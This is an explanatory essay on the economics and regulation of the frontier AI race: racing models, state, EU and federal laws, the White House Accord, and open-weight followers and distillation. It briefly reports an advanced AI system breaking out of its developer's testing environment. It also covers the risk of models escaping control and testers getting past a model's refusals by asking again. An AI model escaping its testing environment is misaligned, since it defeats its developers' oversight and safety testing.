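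Firms can also make progress in secret, since rivals may not learn what a model can do until its developer releases it. Suppose rivals take six months to find out, and safety knowledge improves half as fast as a firm can develop AI at top speed. If one firm secretly raced while its rival moved only as fast as safety knowledge allowed, the racing firm would be ahead by three months' worth of top-speed progress before the rival noticed. The rival could then race too, but the first firm would keep its lead.

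At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough, but at high levels it can last however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as those from METR, could shorten the delay by working inside companies and reporting on unreleased models.

In this model, earlier detection can only help, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it can also do harm. The firms understand each other's motives and can resume racing if the other cheats, so neither has to risk stopping permanently when it doesn't trust its rival. A developer considering a pause of a few months is in a similar position, except that it may misjudge its rival's motives.

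### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them. Suppose that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 9. Otherwise, the first firm to build it gains 1. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 from building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. But if a rival will build AGI anyway at the same risk, a firm can expect −1.8 from staying out and −1.4 from joining the race with an even chance of winning.

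Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in their model, firms move resources from safety to speed as competition grows. When the number of firms is below a critical level, achieving AGI is worthwhile for them on average. Above that level, they would be better off if nobody achieved it, yet they all race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why AI executives invest billions in the technology while calling for regulation. A common limit would relieve the pressure that each firm puts on the others.

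In the two-firm example, each firm races only because the other does, so if one withdrew for good, the other would have no reason to continue. If one of five firms withdrew, the other four would still have reason to race one another. This suggests that one company's exit is more likely to end a race between two leaders than a race among many firms.

A firm may be able to slow its competitors without leaving the field. According to UChicago Harris, if one company commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off, but the commitment has to be credible. Anthropic's promise to pause could have been such a commitment, but the company dropped it before having to carry it out.

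### Whether fewer competitors make the race safer

A withdrawal also reduces the number of competitors. In Gan's main case, the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that having more firms increases the danger. In Polborn's 2025 model, however, extra players usually don't raise the risk unless they are keener than the existing ones.

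The disagreement comes largely from how much of the added danger each competitor takes into account. In Polborn's model, a player that becomes less cautious than the others is exposed to all of the added risk, however many rivals it has. In Gan's main case, each lab contributes a smaller share of the total danger as the number of labs grows, so a lab protects itself less by slowing down. It also has more rivals from whom it can win the prize.

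Gan's main case also assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the total danger when all labs move at a given common pace. In another version, each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger at that pace. Each lab may then slow down as the number of labs grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

The two versions differ greatly in how much the remaining labs cut their research after one of three leaves, but only slightly in the resulting risk. In the main case, the two labs cut their research to 11% and the risk falls to 53%. If each lab brings its own danger, they cut it only to about 35%, but the risk still falls to about 56% because the departing lab's danger is gone.

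In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leading firm's progress creates danger. They conjecture that if firms close behind the leader also added to the danger, one firm's exit could make the race safer for the others and so encourage them to keep racing longer.

A developer's resources would not disappear if it shut down. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its computing power, so rivals could take over much of that capacity, and they could also hire many of its staff. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if there are many firms, but can make it safer if there are few, because each firm can put the extra resources into safety work as well as speed.

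### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful developer can do more good by taking part than by staying out. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", such a developer shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. Other companies can adopt published safety methods and may copy practices that attract good staff, and detailed risk reports can help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei claims that Anthropic can in this way make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

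Gan's model leaves out this kind of influence, because each lab's danger depends only on its own pace, but it can show how strong the influence would need to be. If a lab's withdrawal would lower the risk from 75% to 56%, staying in the race would lower it as much only if the lab's example cut the danger from all three labs by about 40%. Six extra months of safety knowledge at the start would have roughly that effect. If one of the two rivals ignored the example, the other rival and the careful lab would have to cut their own danger by about 60%. These are minimum figures, because labs in the model race faster when safety improves.

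Nobody has measured Anthropic's influence in these terms. Some rivals followed it in publishing safety policies and adding filters against biological weapons, but the best-rated developers have retreated from their promises to pause.

Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Because Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", he thinks spreading them is not worth the extra speed. Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, though with less influence.

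Mowshowitz likes that Anthropic's recruits tell other companies which responsible practice won them over, but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they think the company wants to hear about. Other employers would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

Second place looks especially attractive if only the leader's progress creates danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A company just behind the leader would then add no danger directly and could still publish its methods and compete for staff, although its pressure might make the leader go faster. In Gan's model, every lab adds danger, even one in second place. If the least strict product determines the risk, as Polborn assumes, a developer that stays stricter than its rivals adds no risk even when it leads. Under that assumption, the case for taking part is strongest and unilateral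 restraint does the least good.

Another defence of staying in front is that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. This reasoning is common in the industry, although Amodei says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Tan calls this extra motive to go first a "saviour premium", and it depends only on what a developer believes about itself and its rivals. According to Tan, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each believe that their own company is safer than its rivals, but at most one of them can be right.

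## Rules that bind a few leading developers

Lawmakers can set the same limit for every leading developer without deciding which one is the safest. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed mainly at leading AI developers, and several proposals for a federal law were circulating in Washington in late 2026.

### Why legislators start with the leaders

Regulators can easily find the companies at the frontier. There are only a few, and they need huge data centres, scarce chips and billions of dollars, all of which leave records. New dangers also tend to appear in their models first. A rule that helps detect a danger in those models gives everyone else time to prepare before slower developers reach the same capability.

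Members of Congress made similar points when they introduced a federal bill in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, who liked that the bill covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, not start-ups. Representative Erin Houchin cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

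A shared minimum requirement also lets the companies it covers take that much care without falling behind one another. If every leading developer must spend six weeks on the same test, each reaches the next capability six weeks later. But a company that chooses to spend ten weeks still gives its rivals a four-week advantage.

### Which developer the rule has to reach

A law based on size can miss the developer that matters most, and in Polborn's model of a shared danger this can leave everyone facing much more risk. Suppose three equally capable developers compete, two careful and one keen to win, with the same preferences and decisiveness of 1 as in the earlier worked example. Without a rule, the lowest risk they can sustain is 14.3%. If a law limits the two careful developers to 4% because they have more revenue, the keen one's best choice is still about 12.8%, and everyone faces that risk.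 If the law limits only the keen developer to 4%, the two careful ones can keep to the same level voluntarily.

The careless developer matters less if it is much weaker than its rivals. If it were a quarter as strong as they are at the same looseness, it would still choose about 14%. If it were a tenth as strong, it would choose only about 4.9%, because even a very loose product would rarely win. The rule therefore has to bind the least cautious developer that is strong enough to compete, whatever its size.

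Among American companies in 2026, the least cautious developer near the front was probably SpaceXAI, given its failing safety grade and its strong model in August. But which developer is least cautious can vary by year and by danger. That is a good reason for a law to cover every developer near the front rather than single out the careless ones.

### The state laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

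New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois followed with SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists what the three have in common, including safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the main difference in Illinois is a requirement for independent audits.

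The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can classify other models the same way based on their capabilities or number of users. The Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest fine |
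|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same thresholds | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
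| EU AI Act (fines from August 2026) | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

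In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds both companies.

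The code therefore restricts what developers do as well as what they publish. But each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so a developer that tolerates more risk can sign the same code and still take more risk, unless the Commission objects.

### Computing power or company size

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses both kinds of threshold and has three tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, describes the duties of the lowest tier.

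| Tier | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also a public safety framework and a yearly independent audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also an assessment by a licensed organisation of whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

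Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power a model will need, and the cloud company that supplies the chips can often check the figure. But computing power becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. If the amount needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later with about 10^25. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss the equally capable model.

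The FRONTIER Act would make this problem hard to correct. It would require the Commerce Department to consider more efficient methods when it reviews the thresholds, but would allow the department only to raise them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

Revenue and spending are easy to audit, and using them as thresholds spares universities and small firms the heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act also counts the revenue of affiliates, so SpaceXAI couldn't escape the top tier because its own models sold badly. But a developer must meet both thresholds to count as large. However careless it was, a start-up that spent $10 billion on building superintelligence and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier.

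A threshold could also depend on what a model can do. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework in August that covers models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. This kind of test tracks danger more closely and still works if training methods become cheaper. But nobody can apply it with confidence until the model exists, so it works better for limits on release than for limits on training.

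### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
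2. An internal team that checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord includes the American developer with the worst safety grade, so it covers more than just the most careful companies. But it sets no penalties, no limit on speed and no requirement to publish the audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is only "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for the companies: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

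Gan uses the model of three racing labs to estimate what such audits could achieve. The table shows what happens if the audits lead every lab to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% |

The labs offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. If safety work has already removed much of the danger, another month of delay removes less, so the labs have less reason to wait.

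Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. In Gan's model, a 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

Most of the gain therefore remains. Raising every lab's safety research to 25% lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, slightly more than when one lab almost stops. The model probably also exaggerates the offset, because labs in it get no reward for serving customers. In the table's last row, the labs put everything left into capability research, but a company that needs revenue to pay for its chips could not do that for long.

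The accord's main weakness in this model is that it does not change the reward for speed. If arriving first gave no advantage in winning the prize, the labs would spend only 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 12%. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping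 its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

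The two bills also treat evaluators differently. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The least demanding auditor could set the standard for audits, much as the least cautious developer is said to set the pace of AI development.

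The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing verification organisations. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make. King defends this approach in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, arguing that licensed assessors can adapt as the technology changes, unlike technical standards written into law.

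The bill's definition of acceptable risk gives those assessors a lot of discretion. Under it, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two licensed assessors who valued those benefits differently could therefore approve very different levels of risk, just as developers with different risk tolerances would.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for violations at $10 million a day. That is only about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, but wilful violations would be crimes.

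Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard instead of fifty. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier version of the act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it blocked so many state laws. The later version blocks fewer state laws.

After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise its draft (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some newer ideas, including those about pacing, because the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks even circulating such a draft was a mistake, because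 legislators could learn from it how little the company would settle for.

Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed something considerably stronger, a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
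2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The law paces the frontier itself.

The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions.

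The fourth element differs most clearly from the accord because it limits speed as well as requiring checks. If every leading developer has to wait, no covered rival can use the time to get ahead.

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project supports the first three elements and likes the waiting period but would make it longer. The group disagrees with Amodei about how to pace frontier AI development. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, while the group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development.

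A regulator can enforce a cap without deciding whether a particular model is safe. Lifland expects any system for blocking models to involve disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still poor, although the group thinks the government should have the power to block them anyway. Gan's common rule is a cap. To slow the labs by a year in the main case, it would limit capability research to 7.7% of each lab's computing power. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from work for customers, and a company could try to disguise research as customer work.

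### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Leading developers have been close to the process. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders (the blueprint is analysed in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August, the White House discussed its unpublished rules with the largest companies, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about it.

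The thresholds partly address Sacks's objection. The cost of an audit that applies only after $1 billion of AI spending is of little concern to a small company, and if anything the exemption helps it catch up. The objection is stronger against a limit on speed, because developers that all slow down equally stay in the same order. A waiting period that began while Anthropic was ahead would help it stay ahead.

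Karpf worries more that the industry will make the rules too weak. Karpf argues that Amodei asks the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, and that evaluators inside a company would either earn industry salaries from its funders or hope for a job there. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Karpf considers bank supervisors different because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

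By that reasoning, Amodei's November proposal is better than Anthropic's earlier voluntary commitment because a law would require the evaluators, though it would still need to settle who paid them. The leaked draft's self-certified evaluators are good evidence for Karpf's concern. Axios also quoted the New York legislator Alex Bores, who accused technology companies of asking for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states.

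Sacks's version of the objection is an argument for fewer rules, while Karpf's is an argument for stronger rules that the companies don't write. Evidence that leading developers influence the rules therefore doesn't show whether Sacks or Karpf is right.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may be violating antitrust law, which treats many agreements to limit output as harm to customers. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Gan notes that the White House Accord may raise similar concerns, since its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards.

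The antitrust objection applies mainly to voluntary agreements. A company that obeys a speed limit set by Congress is not conspiring with its rivals, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby for legislation. The legal risk therefore gives careful developers another reason to prefer a law to a voluntary agreement. Gan also distinguishes agreements about safety standards or the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but does not conclude that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

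### Disclosure without limits on conduct

The state laws mostly require companies to tell the public what they do. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and can weaken it. Under SB 53, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause by publishing the new policy and its reasons for the change. A company can therefore match a less careful rival openly and legally.

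Defenders of disclosure can reply that it makes matching harder to hide, and that governments need the information to set sensible limits. Disclosure could also help developers restrain themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms are more willing to slow down when they can quickly see whether a rival has done the same. Incident reports and yearly audits wouldn't show them this, because they cover accidents and past compliance, not how fast a company is advancing. Requiring developers to report large training runs as they begin would be more useful for this purpose, even without a limit on those runs.

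## Developers outside the rules: fast followers, open-weight and foreign developers

A rule that slows only a few leading developers leaves everyone else free to continue. Fast followers reproduce the leaders' capabilities some months later, usually at lower cost. Open-weight developers publish trained models that anyone can download, run and modify. Foreign developers may be outside a government's jurisdiction. Some companies, such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, fit all three descriptions. Both are Chinese, release their weights and follow some months behind the American leaders.

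### What the laws miss

A developer can avoid a law by training with less computing power than the law's threshold, and followers often do this without trying. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. That is below Europe's threshold of 10^25 and far below California's 10^26. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests. Grok 4, which xAI released about six months earlier, scored 147.4 after using perhaps 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 80 times as many. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the scores are too close to show which model is more capable. Still, California's threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, despite their similar scores.

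The European Commission could designate a model like Kimi K2.5 anyway, and followers may soon exceed the thresholds. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, as by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the law. The EU AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a systemic risk. People who download and modify the model are much harder to regulate. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations. Retraining a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens (short pieces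 of text) takes less than a four-thousandth of that amount.

Safeguards on open-weight models can be very easy to remove or bypass. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, people who have the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The developer cannot monitor copies on private computers, ban their users or take the copies back. A regulator could order the developer to stop distributing a dangerous model, but by then the model might be on thousands of machines.

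Foreign developers that offer models in the EU must follow the AI Act. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or revenue in Europe, and American states have the same difficulty with companies overseas. Foreign developers may also face rules at home. Since 2023, for example, China has required many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but those rules deal largely with content and do not limit how fast a company can build more capable models.

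### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI, slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which no model of any kind was significantly better.

This method favors followers. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would lengthen the lag to six months. The lag also looks longer when estimated from the gap in points. That gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024,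 so the average gap equals about seven months of progress.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis and gives a much shorter lag of 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. For hacking ability, the latest figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, is a lag of six to seven months.

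| Who is behind | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese models, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| GLM-5.2, general ability (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

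AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which can take dozens of steps, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed.

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests. Leading companies also leave some of their strongest models unreleased, so outsiders can't measure how far open models lag behind those.

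These figures measure how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that followers have now. Followers could take much more or less time than that to reach today's frontier. When yaroslavvb made the calculation, GLM-5.2 had matched a model only 3.4 months old, but it scored 51 while the best closed model scored 60. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest American models.

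### How followers catch up

Followers have stayed this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay examines how a developer might make up for such a gap.

A follower can invent cheaper training methods of its own, as DeepSeek has. Being short of computing power gives it a reason to try risky ideas that might save some. But testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch AI doubts that followers innovate faster overall, since OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including the first reasoning models.

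Copying the leaders' methods is quicker. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work.

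Diminishing returns to training compute may also help followers. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a standard formula for a language model's error in predicting text, *L* = 1.7 + 1070*C*^(−0.155), where *C* is the number of operations used in training. Using ten times as many operations lowers the error by about 0.18 when starting from 10^21, but by only about 0.04 when starting from 10^25. They conclude that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones. They are less sure that this holds for learning by trial and error, which developers now use to train much of a model's reasoning ability.

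Finally, followers can train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A much smaller model trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, but the smallest such model scored only 33.8%. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a follower get several times as much out of its computing power, though probably not ten times as much. A follower still has to do some trial-and-error training itself, and it can't copy a model it can't use.

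### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many might have looked like ordinary customers. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts to copy their models that month, according to Just Security.

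The accusations grew over the year. In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. By September it had named seven Chinese developers, WDEZ reported. The same month, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies jointly warned about six Chinese companies. The agencies concluded that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop.

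China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times). In July, Beijing had accused American firms of training their own models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026)). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, also in the Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the Global Times' request for comment when the newspaper published the article.

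The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic describes it as a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models, but objects to Chinese companies using it on Claude without permission. How much of the followers' progress came from distillation matters more here than whether the practice was fair. The number of exchanges doesn't measure that contribution, and the American companies have an interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying.

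ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a partial test of whether followers need distillation. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic did not include ByteDance in its accusations. If the report is accurate, distillation speeds followers up, but a large company can keep developing models without it.

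### Whether slowing the leaders slows the followers

The main disagreement about rules for leading developers is over how followers would respond. Critics expect followers to carry on and take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that America cannot pause because China will not, and Favaro and Clark warn about letting the least cautious actors catch up. Both arguments depend on followers carrying on. Others reply that followers rely on the leaders to show what works and to supply outputs for training, so slowing the leaders would slow the followers too.

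Both could be partly right. Suppose that followers are seven months behind and a rule delays the leaders' next major capability by four months. The followers' dependence is the share of that delay that passes on to them. In the table, month zero is when the leaders would have reached the capability without the rule.

| | Leaders reach it | Followers reach it | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months |
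| Full dependence | Month 4 | Month 11 | 7 months |
| Half dependence | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 months |
| No dependence | Month 4 | Month 7 | 3 months |

The leaders stay ahead in every case, but the rule's effect on public safety varies widely. With full dependence, unregulated developers reach the dangerous capability four months later, and everyone still has seven months to prepare after seeing it in the leaders' models. With no dependence, unregulated developers reach it on the original date, leaving only three months to prepare.

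AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A rule that shortened this window by delaying the leading developers might therefore make some attacks more likely, even if those developers used the extra time to make their own models safer.

If a rule delays the leaders by *D* months, the followers' lag shrinks from *L* months to *L* − (1 − *k*)*D*, where *k* is the followers' dependence on the leaders, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). With a seven-month lag, fully dependent followers would stay behind after any delay, half-dependent followers after a delay of less than 14 months, and independent followers after a delay of less than seven. If the true lag were four months, a four-month delay would eliminate it unless followers were at least partly dependent.

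Nobody has directly measured how much followers depend on the leaders. A fairly steady lag could result from copying, but it could also arise if both sides' computing power grew at a similar rate, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. Progress at the frontier has also never stopped for long enough to show what followers would do. Followers seem unlikely to depend entirely on the leaders, because they do a lot of their own research. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Some dependence still seems likely, given how quickly companies reproduced OpenAI's reasoning model.

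How much followers depend on leaders also varies with the rule. If a law delays the release of a finished model, followers have to wait for its outputs, but if it delays training, the leaders' existing models stay on sale and followers can keep learning from them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that better detection could also weaken companies that rely on distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Dependence should fall as a slowdown continues, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

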